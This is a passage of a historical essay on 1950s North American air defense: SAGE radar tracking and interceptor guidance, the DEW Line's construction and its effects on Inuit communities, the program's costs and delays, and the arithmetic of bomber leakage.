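The numbers a and b, usually between 0 and 1, set how much weight each new report gets. Suppose a track puts a bomber at 100 nautical miles, flying at 480 knots, and reports arrive every 12 seconds. The predicted position is 101.6. The radar reports 102.0, a difference of 0.4. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the new position is 101.8 and the new speed is 504 knots. With both numbers set at 1, the computer would accept the report in full and raise the speed to 600 knots, although the whole difference might be a measuring error. Low weights make the track steadier but slower to follow a real turn. *Tracking Study* (Quigley, 1972), a British naval report, later applied the Kalman filter to radar tracking. This method recalculates the weights as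 the estimates become more or less certain.

A report that matched no track might come from a newly arrived aircraft or from noise. In parts of the Cape Cod area, the computer stored such reports and started a track if it received two in five consecutive turns of the antenna. Wieser called this criterion arbitrary, but it helped distinguish aircraft from noise. A radar that detects an aircraft on half its turns has a 94 percent chance of detecting it again within four turns of the first report, while noise would seldom produce a second report in a plausible place so soon. Where noise was heavy, people could start the tracks themselves, and engineers could choose either method for each area of the Cape Cod System.

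### Working out whose aircraft it was

A track alone didn't show whether an aircraft was a bomber or an airliner. IBM describes three ways of finding out. Some aircraft carried a radio set called Mark X, which identified them automatically by answering a coded signal from the ground. Pilots crossing the coast had to fly along fixed corridors, give prearranged check words and perform check maneuvers. Military and commercial pilots had to file flight plans, which a separate office sent to the direction center by teletype.

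The computer continuously compared the tracks with the flight plans. It counted how often each aircraft strayed from its planned course and notified an operator every time, which relieved people of most of the routine checking. But an aircraft with a missing or mismatched flight plan was not necessarily hostile, as the crews of the Mid-Canada Line had learned from the bush pilots. An unknown could be a lost airliner or a Soviet bomber, and an officer had to decide which, sometimes by sending a fighter to look.

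The operators worked at consoles with a 19-inch round screen that showed a map of the sector. Symbols and arrows marked each aircraft's position and course. Every two and a half seconds the computer produced about two hundred kinds of display. Each operator could choose the ones he needed, and the computer could force urgent ones onto his screen. A second, smaller screen showed text, such as the weather at an air base or the reason the computer had rejected the operator's last instruction.

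The operator selected an aircraft with a light gun, a hand-held light detector. He set a switch for the action he wanted, such as "start tracking," and held the gun over the aircraft's symbol. The tube drew its symbols one after another, so the time at which the gun detected a flash identified the symbol. Operators also used the gun to assign identification numbers to aircraft, according to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*.

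### Choosing a weapon and a course

Once an officer had declared an aircraft hostile, his colleagues in the weapons room had to choose a weapon to send against it. Air bases reported how many interceptors they had ready, and the computer kept count of those already committed. An operator could have the computer display the points at which different weapons might meet the aircraft. After he chose one, the computer calculated the weapon's course.

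Suppose that a bomber is 200 nautical miles due north of an interceptor's base and flying east at 480 knots. The interceptor flies at 600 knots. If its pilot heads for the bomber's present position, the bomber will be gone when he arrives. He has to aim ahead of it, at a point that both aircraft will reach together. To do that he must move east exactly as fast as the bomber does. If his heading is an angle θ east of north, then

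600 × sin θ = 480

so sin θ = 0.8 and θ is about 53 degrees. The rest of his speed takes him north:

√(600² − 480²) = 360 knots

At a closing speed of 360 knots, the interceptor covers the 200-nautical-mile gap in 0.556 hours, or about 33 minutes. By then it has flown 333 nautical miles and the bomber has flown 267. This calculation ignores wind and the time the interceptor needs to take off and climb.

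A pilot who instead kept his nose pointed at the bomber would fly a long curve and end up chasing it from behind. From the same starting positions, this would take about 56 minutes and 556 nautical miles. Calculating a collision course saved 23 minutes and the fuel for 223 nautical miles, so each base could defend a much larger area.

The calculation assumes that the bomber will hold its course. After ten minutes, both aircraft in the example have moved 80 nautical miles east and the interceptor has also moved 60 north, so the bomber is still due north of it, now 140 nautical miles away. If the bomber turns south, straight toward the interceptor, the two can meet in another 8 minutes. If the bomber turns north, the interceptor gains on it at only 120 knots and would have to fly 700 nautical miles over 70 more minutes to catch it. The pilot would probably have to turn back for lack of fuel,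 although the bomber would also have turned away from its target.

Small errors in the track also matter. If the estimated speed is wrong by 24 knots, the bomber will be 13 nautical miles from its predicted position after 33 minutes. The computer dealt with both turns and errors by recalculating the course as new radar reports arrived.

### Getting the orders to the pilot

By 1959 SAGE could send orders to interceptors by voice or through a data link, a radio channel that carried digital messages from the computer to the aircraft. At Wieser's demonstration in 1953, the computer displayed the heading as a number and a controller read it to the pilot over the radio. In earlier experiments, engineers had sent headings over a data link directly into an autopilot, so the computer on the ground steered the aircraft.

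A data link avoided the delay of reading orders aloud and allowed one controller to handle more fighters. The computer brought the interceptor close enough to the bomber for the pilot to finish the attack with his own equipment, then calculated his course home. The ground track therefore had to be accurate enough for the pilot to find the bomber once he arrived.

### How BOMARC was steered

BOMARC was a pilotless interceptor that looked much like a small jet fighter, with wings and a body about 45 feet long. A rocket boosted it from an upright launcher. Lethbridge's *Bomarc A Fact Sheet* lists a range of 230 miles for the BOMARC A. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists 440 miles for the BOMARC B, which entered service in 1961.

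An officer at the direction center decided whether to fire. The missile then climbed and cruised toward the bomber while the computer sent it course corrections by radio, much as it did for a piloted interceptor. Near the target the missile dived, and once a small radar in its nose had locked on, it steered itself and exploded when it came closest to the bomber. In August 1958 an IBM computer at Kingston, New York, guided a BOMARC fired from Cape Canaveral, about 1,500 miles away, to a drone over the sea. The test was good evidence that an operator did not have to be near the missile, but one drone is a far easier target than a bomber fleet.

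A BOMARC's speed changes the interception triangle. If the missile in the earlier example cruised at 1,400 knots, an assumed speed of nearly two and a half times that of sound, it would have to steer only about 20 degrees east of north. It would meet the bomber after about 9 minutes and 213 nautical miles (245 ordinary miles). The bomber would therefore be just out of reach of a BOMARC A, even though it was only 230 miles away when the officer fired. The missile's range has to cover the distance to the meeting point, so a bomber that is crossing or flying away must be closer at launch to be within reach.

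A commercial in the collection *IBM Computers, 1960s* showed an officer firing a BOMARC, the computer adjusting the missile's flight as the target maneuvered, and the target exploding. The narrator promised "no escape." The order of events was roughly right, but the promise depended on the radar never losing the target. An enemy could break the ground guidance without outrunning the missile, either by flying below radar coverage or by jamming the radars with radio noise that drowned out their echoes.

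### Handing aircraft to the next center

A bomber could cross a sector in less than an hour, and an interception might begin in one sector and end in another. When an aircraft neared the boundary, the computer automatically sent its track to the neighboring center, so operators there could keep following it without detecting it again. IBM calls this "crosstelling." Several centers shared a telephone line, and each computer accepted only messages addressed to it or to all centers on the line.

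The direction centers also sent summaries to a combat center, which oversaw a division of three or more sectors. Its computer, the AN/FSQ-8, was nearly the same as a direction center's but received no raw radar data. The officers there followed the whole battle and moved weapons between sectors. If one sector was running out of interceptors, they could assign it some from a neighboring sector. The officers telephoned their instructions to the direction centers, although the summaries they received were sent automatically.

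Warnings from the DEW Line reached the SAGE sites through the joint command's operations center in Colorado. IBM lists "manual plotting" of distant early warning information among the tasks at a combat center. The Arctic radars were therefore not part of SAGE's automatic tracking, which began only when a bomber came within range of the radars connected to SAGE's computers.

### The AN/FSQ-7

Each direction center was a windowless concrete building, typically four stories high and 150 feet square. The AN/FSQ-7 computer filled the second floor. It had almost 60,000 vacuum tubes, glass electronic switches and amplifiers that transistors later replaced. Popular Electronics' *SAGE Defense Operation* (1956) gave the figure as 25,000, perhaps counting only one of the installation's two computers.

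SAGE used two computers because tubes fail. If, for example, each tube lasted 100,000 hours on average, or more than eleven years, a computer with 30,000 of them would still have one fail about every 3 hours and 20 minutes. Not every failure would stop the machine. But if the computing stopped, Everett and colleagues wrote, "the sector is without air defense," so a system that had to run day and night could not depend on a single computer.

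One computer therefore ran the battle while the other stood by. Technicians used the standby machine for repairs and for tests that exposed weakening parts before they failed. The active computer copied changes in the air picture to the standby several times a minute, so the standby could take over in a few seconds and the operators hardly noticed. Without those copies, the staff would have had to rebuild every track after a failure, which would have been almost as bad as losing both machines.

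The designers did not duplicate everything. If a console or telephone receiver failed, the center lost some data but the rest of it kept working. Minor calculation errors also tended to disappear, because the computer soon repeated the calculation with new radar reports. But both computers were on the same floor and ran the same program, so the second computer gave no protection against a programming mistake that affected both or a bomb that hit the building.

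Each computer's main memory consisted of tiny magnetic rings called cores. A core magnetized in one direction stood for a 1 and in the other direction for a 0. Reading or writing a word took six microseconds, and the computer carried out about 75,000 instructions a second. In the version Everett and colleagues described, the memory held 8,192 words of 32 bits each, or 32 kilobytes.

The air defense program had 75,000 instructions, about nine times as many as the core memory could hold. The engineers kept most of it on magnetic drums, spinning cylinders that held far more than the cores but took longer to read. A short control program brought each part into core memory when it was due to run, then replaced it with the next. Routines for tracking and guidance might run every few seconds, and every routine ran at least once a minute. The control program kept to this timetable even when there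 was little air traffic, so if the computer finished early, it waited until the next routine was due.

The drums also held incoming messages until the computer was ready for them. A center could receive more than 10,000 bits a second from hundreds of sources, all transmitting independently. Some messages spent several seconds on the drum, so the equipment recorded when each had arrived. Otherwise, the computer might have treated an aircraft's old position as its current one. To speed up processing, the engineers split each 32-bit word into two halves, one for the aircraft's east-west position and one for its north-south position. A single instruction could work on both halves at once, which nearly doubled the speed of these calculations.

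### What people still did

SAGE was semi-automatic because people made the decisions while the computer did most of the calculating. In a direction center, more than a hundred officers and airmen removed false echoes, started some tracks by hand, identified doubtful aircraft, chose weapons and gave the order to fire. Wieser said people would "make decisions and improvise" while the machine did routine work under their supervision.

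The engineers had two reasons for this arrangement. They wanted officers to judge which aircraft were hostile and which weapons to commit, since a mistake could mean shooting down an airliner. They also gave people some jobs that the computers of the 1950s did badly. Everett and colleagues thought an operator could recognize certain patterns faster than any computer they had. Better computers might later take over pattern recognition without changing who had the authority to fire.

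According to *SAGE Programming Agency* (1971), a description of the organization that maintained the software, some parts of the program ran automatically and others semi-automatically, and operators could change how they worked by pressing switches. A crew could leave more to the computer on a busy night and intervene more when the situation was unclear.

The officers in charge still depended on the computer. They saw symbols that the program had already matched, smoothed and filtered. If it had assigned a radar report to the wrong aircraft, an officer might make a sensible decision based on a false picture. Operators could call up radar data and ask for more information. But SAGE had replaced hand plotters because they couldn't keep up, and its operators couldn't check hundreds of tracks by hand during an attack either.

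### What the design took for granted

The designers expected radars and weapons to improve, so they built SAGE to accommodate new ones. IBM claimed that new weapons for defending small areas could join the system with only minor changes to the program. Engineers could also connect more and better radars. SAGE could therefore adapt to a faster bomber or a new interceptor, within the limits of the computer and the telephone lines, but not to every kind of attack.

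The sequence depended on the target staying in the air for hours. Crews in the Arctic had to report it, officers had to put the bases on alert, and the computer had to collect several radar reports before it could calculate a reliable course. The interceptor in the example then needed 33 minutes to reach the bomber, about as long as an ICBM's entire flight.

Tracking also required the radars to detect the same target repeatedly, and the target to move little enough between reports for the computer to match them. A bomber flying at 480 knots covers about 3 km in 12 seconds. A missile that travels 10,000 km in half an hour averages about 67 km every 12 seconds, and most of its path is far above the altitudes that SAGE's radars covered. The mathematics of prediction also applies to missiles, so the program could have predicted a missile's path if it had received suitable data. However, neither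 a piloted interceptor nor a BOMARC could have climbed high enough to meet one.

Even against bombers, SAGE could work only if its own parts survived until the bombers arrived. Radars had to keep sending reports, telephone lines had to carry them, and the direction center needed power and a working computer. The paired computers, automatic hand-overs and repeated course corrections all depended on these conditions. An enemy who could strike the centers before his bombers came within range would not have to evade the interceptors.

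## How the lines and SAGE were built, how long it took and what it cost

According to Schaffel, when the National Security Council reviewed its air defense decisions of late 1953 and early 1954, it did not expect the Soviet Union to have a significant capability for strategic nuclear attack until July 1957. The Air Force took over the DEW Line in August 1957 and opened the first SAGE sector almost a year after the July date. The last SAGE center began work in 1963.

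| Stage | DEW Line | Months from approval | SAGE | Months from approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | 1946 | 86 to 97 before | 1950 | 37 to 48 before |
| Prototype | Illinois station, 1953 | 2 to 13 before | Cape Cod System, 1953 | 1 to 12 before |
| Approval | February 1954 | 0 | January 1954 | 0 |
| Main contractor | Western Electric told to proceed, December 1954 | 10 after | IBM chosen to build the computers, late 1953 | 1 to 3 before |
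| First working unit | Western and central stations ready to occupy, end of 1956 | 34 after | New York sector, June 1958 | 53 after |
| Completion | August 1957 | 42 after | Last United States center, December 1961; North Bay, Ontario, 1963 | 95 after; 108 to 119 after |

### Time spent deciding and time spent building

The DEW Line took longer to decide on than to build. The Army Air Forces, the predecessor of the Air Force, proposed a radar line across the far north in 1946, but little came of it until the Summer Study scientists revived the idea in 1952. Eisenhower approved it about a year and a half later. Officials then took ten months to get Canada's consent, agree on a route and appoint a contractor. Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the Bell telephone system, took another 32 months to build the stations and hand them over.

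Some of the delay did no harm, because the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb in 1946, and even in 1952 the automatic alarms and over-the-horizon radio that made the line practical were still new. The dispute of 1952 and 1953 accounts for at most about 18 months of the delay, and Western Electric's engineers spent much of that time testing.

Most of SAGE's delay came after approval. When the National Security Council ordered the system installed in January 1954, Lincoln Laboratory had a working experiment but did not yet have a production computer, a converter for the radar sites or a master program. The first sector took 53 months, and the last center in the United States opened 42 months after that. The Pinetree Line, which used conventional radars, took only about three years from the 1951 agreement until nearly all its stations were working.

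### Testing the DEW Line before anyone had approved it

In December 1952, while it still opposed building the line, the Air Force hired Western Electric to put up experimental stations. Matthew Farish and Whitney Lackenbauer describe the work in a chapter of Bocking and Martin's *Ice Blink*, a collection on the environmental history of the north. The company built its first station in a cornfield near Streator, Illinois, under an inflated dome 55 feet across. The station was running by 1953 and later served as the training school for the line's crews. Security rules kept the company from telling neighboring farmers what the station was for, and the farmers were not very cooperative.

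A second group went to Barter Island, on the north coast of Alaska, in early 1953. Psychologists first tested the recruits to see how they would cope with isolation. William Barrie, a Canadian radar engineer, calibrated the equipment there and received daily instructions by teletype from New York and elsewhere. Security was so strict that he could not look at his own test results.

Schaffel counts 18 sites on this test line, across northern Alaska and into Canada, while Farish and Lackenbauer mention three stations between Barter Island and a point just over the Canadian border. Those three may have been only part of the line. In both accounts, the equipment was working by early 1954, around the time Eisenhower gave his approval.

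Based on the tests, Western Electric chose a flat-roofed plywood module, about 28 feet long, which workers could assemble from factory-made panels. They mounted the modules on skids, towed them into place with tractors and joined them end to end in a "train." An auxiliary station had one train of about 25 modules, a main station had two trains, and an intermediate station had five modules. The trains stood on pilings driven into the frozen ground and pointed into the prevailing wind, so that snow blew underneath instead of piling up against the walls. The designers allowed for winds of 125 miles an hour and two inches of ice.

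Western Electric also began looking for sites in 1953. It wanted unmarried engineers under 35 for the survey parties, men who were war veterans, enjoyed the outdoors and knew radio or radar. The Canadian air force's excellent aerial photographs were taken from too high up to show everything the engineers needed, so the parties flew the route at low level and inspected possible sites on the ground. In October 1953, four months before Eisenhower's decision, the company reported that it had found a feasible route.

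By the spring of 1954 the tests had answered most of the Air Force's doubts. Its staff still had reports of false alarms from the short-range radars, but the Lincoln scientists were confident they could fix the problem, and the Air Force accepted this kind of risk to save time. The scientists were wrong about the FPS-23, whose false alarms continued for years after the line opened.

### Three contractors and two summers

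Canada agreed to the DEW Line in principle in September 1954, and a joint study group recommended a route in November. In December the Defense Department put Western Electric in charge of the whole job, from design to testing. (Schaffel names the contractor as General Electric, but the other histories all give Western Electric.) Construction had already started when the company signed a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract the following July. Under such a contract the government pays the builder's expenses and an agreed profit, so work can begin before anyone knows the price, but the builder has less reason to keep the price down.

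Ships could reach most of the DEW Line sites only from about July until ice closed the water in September, so missing one season could delay construction by a year. The line was approved and its contractor appointed too late to use the summer of 1954. However, an earlier start might not have helped much, because the Air Force did not approve the new radars until late that year.

Western Electric divided the route into three sections and gave them to different builders, so that work could go on along the whole line at once. Two American firms shared the western section, mostly in Alaska, two Vancouver firms took the central one, and the Foundation Company, of Montreal, had the eastern one. According to Air Defense Command, a small party would reach a site by ski-plane or snow tractor and clear just enough ground for a twin-engine transport to land. The transport brought in a small bulldozer,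 which the party used to scrape out a 6,000-foot runway for the Air Force's largest cargo aircraft. These could then deliver heavy equipment before the ships came.

In the first half of 1955, the Air Force made 1,183 flights and commercial carriers another 5,074. Icebreakers and survey ships spent the spring looking for safe channels through uncharted water. Ice between Point Barrow and Herschel Island that summer was the worst on record, but convoys from Seattle and Halifax still delivered 127,000 tons. Aircraft brought about 50,000 tons that year, river barges 8,000, and tractors pulling sleds 4,000, for a total of about 189,000 tons. Fuel and lubricants came to some 95,000 tons, half of the total if the shipping figures include them.

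Carriers delivered another 167,000 tons in 1956, bringing the two-year total to 356,000. Western Electric reported moving 460,000 tons from the United States and Canada to the Arctic, but that figure probably also includes the test stations and later deliveries.

Speed also caused waste. Surveyors were still finishing the Alaskan sites in the second half of 1955, after builders had begun work elsewhere. C. J. Marshall, a Canadian official on the survey team, watched a tired construction crew drag its tents and equipment five miles because it had camped in the wrong place.

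Twenty-five people died in aircraft accidents during construction, 15 in 1955 and 10 in 1956. The schedule depended on small planes that had to land at improvised strips in bad weather. Air Defense Command does not say how many of the deaths were due to haste. The western and central stations were ready to occupy by the end of 1956, and the eastern ones followed a few weeks later. Air Defense Command's historian estimated that a project of this size would ordinarily have taken twice as long.

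The Summer Study scientists estimated in 1952 that the line could be working by the end of 1954 if the government started a crash program at once. It began working more than two and a half years after that date. Their estimate of the building time looks closer, since they allowed a little over two years and Western Electric took 32 months. But a program begun in 1952 would also have had to include the testing and surveys that Western Electric finished before 1955. The company took 56 months from its first contract.

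### Accepting the line before the tests were finished

Western Electric ran more than a million tests and declared the line ready on July 31, 1957. The Air Force took possession on August 13, before it had finished testing. It put off its own trials until 1958, partly because the land lines to the operations center in Colorado Springs were not complete.

The DEW Line was therefore officially complete before it was dependable. If "finished" means that crews could detect an aircraft and get a readable message south, the line was finished at the end of 1958, when most of the garbling had stopped. By that measure it took four years and ten months from approval, rather than the official three and a half years. Accepting the line early still let crews begin work while engineers repaired the circuits, and a partly reliable warning was better than none.

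### Canada's terms

Most of the DEW Line stood on Canadian soil, and the United States paid for all of it. Canada was already paying for the Mid-Canada Line. In exchange for Canada's consent to the DEW Line, the United States explicitly recognized its claim to sovereignty in the far north, which it had deliberately avoided doing until then. American officials also agreed to use Canadian labor and materials.

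On May 5, 1955, Canada set out its conditions, which included the right, "on reasonable notice, to take over the operation and manning" of any station on Canadian territory, provided Canada kept it working effectively in association with the United States. At the end of 1958, American officers held five of the six military posts at each of the four main stations in Canada. After visiting the line, George Pearkes, the Canadian defense minister, asked for a larger Canadian share. Air Defense Command saw no advantage in a change and tried to dissuade its superiors, but in February 1959 Canadian officers took five of seven posts at each station, including command of the sector. Civilian employees of an American company continued to do most of the work.

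### The people who lived there

Nobody asked the Inuit whether they wanted the line. The planners treated acquiring the land as a technical matter, covered in a section of their site reports headed "Acquisition of Lands." According to Farish and Lackenbauer, the first stations surprised the Inuvialuit, the Inuit of the western Canadian Arctic, and the failure to consult them affected people deeply. Many families eventually moved close to the stations, where a father might find a job.

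J. D. Ferguson, a social scientist working for the Canadian government, visited Cambridge Bay in 1956 while builders were putting up a main station. The contractors were giving out water, delivering the mail, offering casual work and lending their machinery, and residents had begun to treat them as the local authority. The superintendent told Ferguson that he did not want to get "mixed up" in community politics, but he could hardly avoid it when he controlled so much of what people needed. Ferguson hoped that life would settle down once people got used to the station. Some Inuit received training, but few found permanent jobs.

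The crews also treated the land around the stations as a dump. Decades later, Canada began a clean-up costing about $500 million to remove debris and contaminated soil. In the summer of 2012, many bags of contaminated soil at Cape Dyer still had to be shipped out. The builders had described the country as empty, which made it easier to leave these costs out of their plans, and none of the 1950s estimates included them.

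### Why the Air Force dropped the Michigan system

SAGE had a competitor until the spring of 1953. A research center at the University of Michigan wanted to adapt the Comprehensive Display System, a British naval system for storing and displaying radar information, and add electronic links between control centers. McMullen notes in *The Birth of SAGE* that the Michigan plan would have spread control of the battle among about 25 centers. Lincoln Laboratory wanted fewer than ten.

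General Chidlaw, who would have to use whatever the Air Force bought, preferred Michigan's proposal, which relied on known techniques, to Lincoln's, which he found "rather nebulous." In October 1952 he suggested that Lincoln work on defense against intercontinental missiles instead. General Nathan Twining, the vice chief of staff, replied that his staff disagreed. They expected missiles to replace bombers gradually and thought the change would not be complete by 1960. RAND's analysts considered Lincoln's system more promising for the 1960s but agreed with Chidlaw about the short term. They advised the Air Force to install the British equipment as it was and improve it later.

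James Killian, the president of MIT, objected to the competition. In January 1953 he asked whether the Air Force had lost faith in Lincoln, and offered to withdraw if an evaluation showed that somebody else could do the job better. The Air Force first tried to keep both projects. In March Harold Talbott, the new Secretary of the Air Force, visited Lincoln and heard that it was short of money and having trouble attracting good scientists. Within two weeks the Air Force decided to stop supporting Michigan.

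When General Earle Partridge, the head of Air Force research, told Chidlaw of the decision in May, he said only that he would not list the reasons. According to Schaffel, the main reason was the money already invested in Lincoln, which the Air Force would lose if MIT left. The decision was therefore less about comparing the two designs than about keeping the people who were building one of them.

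Lincoln had said that its system could start work by 1955, a year before Michigan's, but it didn't start until 1958. Nobody built the Michigan system, so we can't know whether it would have been late too. But dropping it left the Air Defense Command with grease pencils and plotting boards for another five years, which was the danger Chidlaw had worried about.

### From Cape Cod to a production computer

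The engineers developed SAGE by enlarging a working model, the Cape Cod System. At the end of 1953 it was about to begin tests with one long-range radar, two short-range radars and no more than 64 aircraft tracks. The engineers added more radars in 1954. The Air Force connected a squadron of fighters to the system and sent SAC's jet bombers through the area on training flights so the fighters could practice against them. Schaffel counts more than 5,000 flights against the system by the time it became an experimental SAGE sector.

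Whirlwind, the computer used in these tests, was a one-of-a-kind laboratory machine. IBM and Lincoln designed the AN/FSQ-7 to replace it. By the end of 1955 the first experimental model, XD-1, was running at Lincoln, where it controlled the experimental sector in New England. IBM was assembling a second at Kingston, New York, for testing.

IBM kept close to its schedule. Early in 1954 it estimated that the first production computer would be ready by May 1, 1956, and it delivered the machine to McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey that June, a month after the building was ready. The New York sector did not open until two years later.

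Burroughs, which made the AN/FST-2 converters for the radar sites, had more trouble. It had expected the simplest version to need 800 vacuum tubes, but by the end of 1955 the count was 3,300. Burroughs was supposed to have delivered four experimental sets by then but had delivered none. It later caught up and had shipped 50 production sets to radar sites by the end of 1958.

### Too few programmers

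Programming was the slowest part. Lincoln had agreed to write two master programs, one for direction centers and one for combat centers. Programmers then had to adapt them to each site, because every sector had its own geography, radars and weapons. They also had to keep updating the programs as equipment and tactics changed.

Few people knew how to program computers in 1955. The Air Force gave much of the programming to RAND because it already employed programmers, and RAND set up a separate organization for them, the System Development Corporation. Everybody also needed time on XD-1, the only suitable computer at the laboratory.

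In June 1956 Lincoln admitted that the master program was almost a year behind. It had promised the program for August 24, 1956, and now expected it around July 1, 1957. Programmers had to test it in the experimental sector before anyone could use it at McGuire, so the opening of the first sector slipped from July 1957 to July 1958. The Air Force gave RAND its own computer in California to speed up the work. The New York sector opened on June 26, 1958, a few days ahead of the revised date but nearly 18 months after the date planned in January 1954.

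To save time, the planners had started the buildings, the computers and the program at about the same time, as is usual in a crash program, but the sector could not open until all three were ready. The computer at McGuire could not be used for air defense until the program was finished, and adding more factories would not have removed this bottleneck.

The crews then needed time to adjust. RAND found that experienced controllers in the first SAGE installations tried to work around the computer because they distrusted it and wanted to keep their old methods. RAND recommended teaching the controllers more about how the program worked.

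### Whether to test first or keep building

When the Air Defense Command's staff reviewed the plan for SAGE late in 1954, they doubted that IBM would deliver on time or that Congress would pay. Some officers wanted to go more slowly, and one proposal was to build the first five sectors and a combat center, test them for a reasonable period and only then order the rest. The command rejected it because there was not enough time.

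The argument resumed in 1956 with better evidence. Lincoln reported that the computers in production had too little memory. According to McMullen, they could track about 100 aircraft at once, while the specification called for 400. Elsewhere he gives the specification as 100. IBM could fix the problem by enlarging the core memory from about 8,000 words to 65,000, but the larger memory would not be ready until about the fifteenth computer, so the Air Force would have to refit the earlier ones.

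The faster of two schedules under consideration would keep production going and complete SAGE in March 1962. The slower one would cut production to one computer every 90 days until the first three sectors had been shown to work, delaying completion until mid-1963. Lincoln, IBM and Burroughs preferred the faster schedule, RAND could accept either, and Western Electric wanted the slower one. IBM and Burroughs stood to gain from steady orders. Partridge, who by then commanded the continental defenses, wanted SAGE as soon as possible, "with whatever capacity it may enjoy," because he thought even a limited version far better than plotting by hand.

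Partridge had the better case if the Soviet Union might attack with bombers before 1962, but the officers who wanted to wait were right to do so if the money would buy a less useful system than expected or the threat might change first. The Air Force approved the faster schedule on December 4, 1956, changed its mind within weeks, and in January 1957 settled on September 1962 as a compromise.

### The budget squeeze

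The Air Force had made the first cut in the autumn of 1955. Because it expected less money for the next three years, it limited deliveries to one computer every two months, which delayed completion from November 1960 to March 1962. It did not consult the Air Defense Command, whose staff seem to have learned about the change only when they saw the proposed schedule.

The pressure grew in 1956, when the bills for computers, buildings and radar equipment began to come due. The Air Force was also starting to pay to run the bases it had already opened. The Air Defense Command's operating budget rose from $150 million in fiscal year 1955 to $252 million in 1957. The command asked for $420 million for 1958, but the Air Force asked Congress for only $305 million.

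The telephone bill caught Congress's attention. SAGE needed so many leased lines that the Air Force told the House Appropriations Committee in 1956 to expect charges of $200 million a year or more. The committee's own investigators concluded that the Air Force had not tried hard enough to get lower rates. General Gordon Blake answered that the law did not allow the Air Force to bargain freely with telephone companies. AT&T did get permission to offer a bulk discount, which it expected to save SAGE $14 million a year. By 1957 the estimate had dropped to $148 million a year, but the discount explains only about a quarter of that reduction.

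Congressmen who had wanted better defenses after the Korean War were less enthusiastic in 1957. Some asked whether the administration was spreading out the spending because the threat had diminished, and Air Force witnesses denied this. When asked about reports that SAGE was sluggish, Lyle Garlock, one of the witnesses, said only that the National Security Council's decision obliged the Air Force to "build the best that we know how to." Schaffel thinks that by 1956 the government had put too much money into SAGE to withdraw.

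In July 1957 the Defense Department stopped all advertising for construction bids while it reviewed military construction. The freeze lasted until November and delayed three direction centers and 30 of the small buildings that housed the converters at radar sites. The Air Force also kept computer production at one every two months, although the latest schedule had assumed that it would double. The planned completion date moved to September 1963 and then, in 1958, to July 1963. The last center in the United States opened in December 1961, ahead of this plan, because the Air Force had by then dropped several others.

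The services meanwhile paid for two overlapping control systems. The Air Force wanted SAGE to assign targets to the Army's antiaircraft missiles, while the Army wanted its own system, Missile Master, partly because it expected an enemy to jam SAGE's radars or cut its communications. In June 1956 the Secretary of Defense gave SAGE overall control but let the Army keep Missile Master as a relay. SAGE sent data at 1,300 bits a second and Missile Master at 750, so engineers had to develop a converter to connect them.

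### What the two systems cost

The Summer Study estimated that the DEW Line would cost $370 million, which Air Defense Command's history gives as "a third of a billion dollars." Both figures exclude yearly running costs. Farish and Lackenbauer note that writers have often put the construction cost near $500 million in 1950s dollars, about a third more than the estimate. Design changes may explain part of the difference. The scientists had planned stations 75 to 125 miles apart, but the finished line had one about every 50 miles because the FPS-23 needed its transmitters and receivers at separate stations.

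The $200 million figure that also appears in the record is only what Western Electric spent with Canadian firms, which it used as a matter of policy. The recent clean-up cost $500 million, about the same as construction in nominal dollars, but construction was much more expensive in real terms because a dollar bought far more in the 1950s than in the 2010s.

Cost estimates for SAGE vary more widely because people counted different things. In January 1954 the Air Defense Command expected a complete system of 46 direction centers to cost $1.128 billion, or about $24.5 million each. Of that, $11.8 million was for the pair of computers in each center. A single computer would have cost $6.3 million, so installing a spare in every center added about $250 million, more than a fifth of the total.

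The installation estimate was a planning figure for a system the Air Force never built in full, and it was made before the converters grew more complicated and the computers needed larger memories. It also excluded the yearly cost of running SAGE. At $148 million a year, the telephone lines alone would have cost as much as the installation estimate in less than eight years.

Estimates in the tens of billions of dollars cover the whole air defense program, including interceptors and radar lines. The National Security Council expected the improvements it approved in 1953 to cost $20 billion over five years. McMullen puts General Bull's estimate at $18 billion to $25 billion over the same period, while Schaffel puts it at $34 billion. The lowest of these figures is about sixteen times the 1954 estimate for SAGE. Most of the money would have gone to the aircraft, missiles and radars that SAGE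 was supposed to direct.

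## How well the system would have stopped a bomber attack

No Soviet bomber ever attacked North America, so the evidence about the finished defenses comes from exercises in which friendly crews played the enemy. The exercise results are hard to judge without working out how many bombers a defense can miss and still succeed.

### The arithmetic of leakage

Leakage is the share of attackers that get through a defense. Suppose that N bombers attack and the defenders stop each one with probability p, independently of the others. On average N(1 − p) bombers get through, and the chance that none does is p to the power N. For 100 bombers, this gives:

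| Share of bombers stopped | Average number that get through | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | practically certain |
| 50% | 50 | practically certain |
| 90% | 10 | 99.997% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

To have even odds of stopping all 100, the defenders would have to stop each bomber with a probability of 99.3 percent.

Before nuclear weapons, an air defense could succeed by shooting down a small share of the bombers on each raid, because the bombers had to keep coming back. If the defenders shoot down one bomber in ten on every raid, only 35 percent of the original force is left after ten raids. A bomber carrying a nuclear weapon has to reach its city only once. Stopping 90 out of 100 bombers would have been remarkable by wartime standards, but the other ten could still destroy ten cities.

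Wartime scores were often far lower. *The Aerospace Defense Command and Antibomber Defense, 1946-1972* (McMullen, 1973) describes 63 Japanese night raids on the American base at Morotai, in the western Pacific, in 1944 and 1945. Ground radar detected 33 of the raids, and 61 night fighters took off to meet them. The fighters destroyed bombers on only five occasions, mostly because their radars malfunctioned.

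To stop a bomber, the defenders had to detect, track, reach and destroy it, and a failure at any step would let it through. If each step succeeded 90 percent of the time, the whole interception would succeed only 66 percent of the time. Adding layers of defense would improve the odds. The defenders planned to meet a bomber first with long-range fighters, then with BOMARC missiles, and finally with the Army's Nike missiles near the cities. If each layer stopped half the bombers that reached it, only one in eight would get through all three.

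That calculation assumes that the layers fail independently, but the fighters and BOMARC relied on the same radars and direction centers. The bombers' chances of getting through were also linked, since they flew in groups and jammed the same radars. A defense might stop all 100 bombers nine times out of ten and none the tenth time because its radars are useless. It would stop 90 percent on average, as in the table, but its chance of stopping every bomber would be 90 percent instead of about 1 in 38,000. Shared failures make both perfect success and total failure more likely than the formula suggests.

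### Sky Shield

General Partridge planned a live test of the whole continental defense for September 1959, but it was canceled days beforehand, under his successor at NORAD, General Laurence Kuter. According to Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test*, NORAD instead held three exercises called Sky Shield between 1960 and 1962. Nearly all civil aircraft in the United States and Canada stayed on the ground during the exercises.

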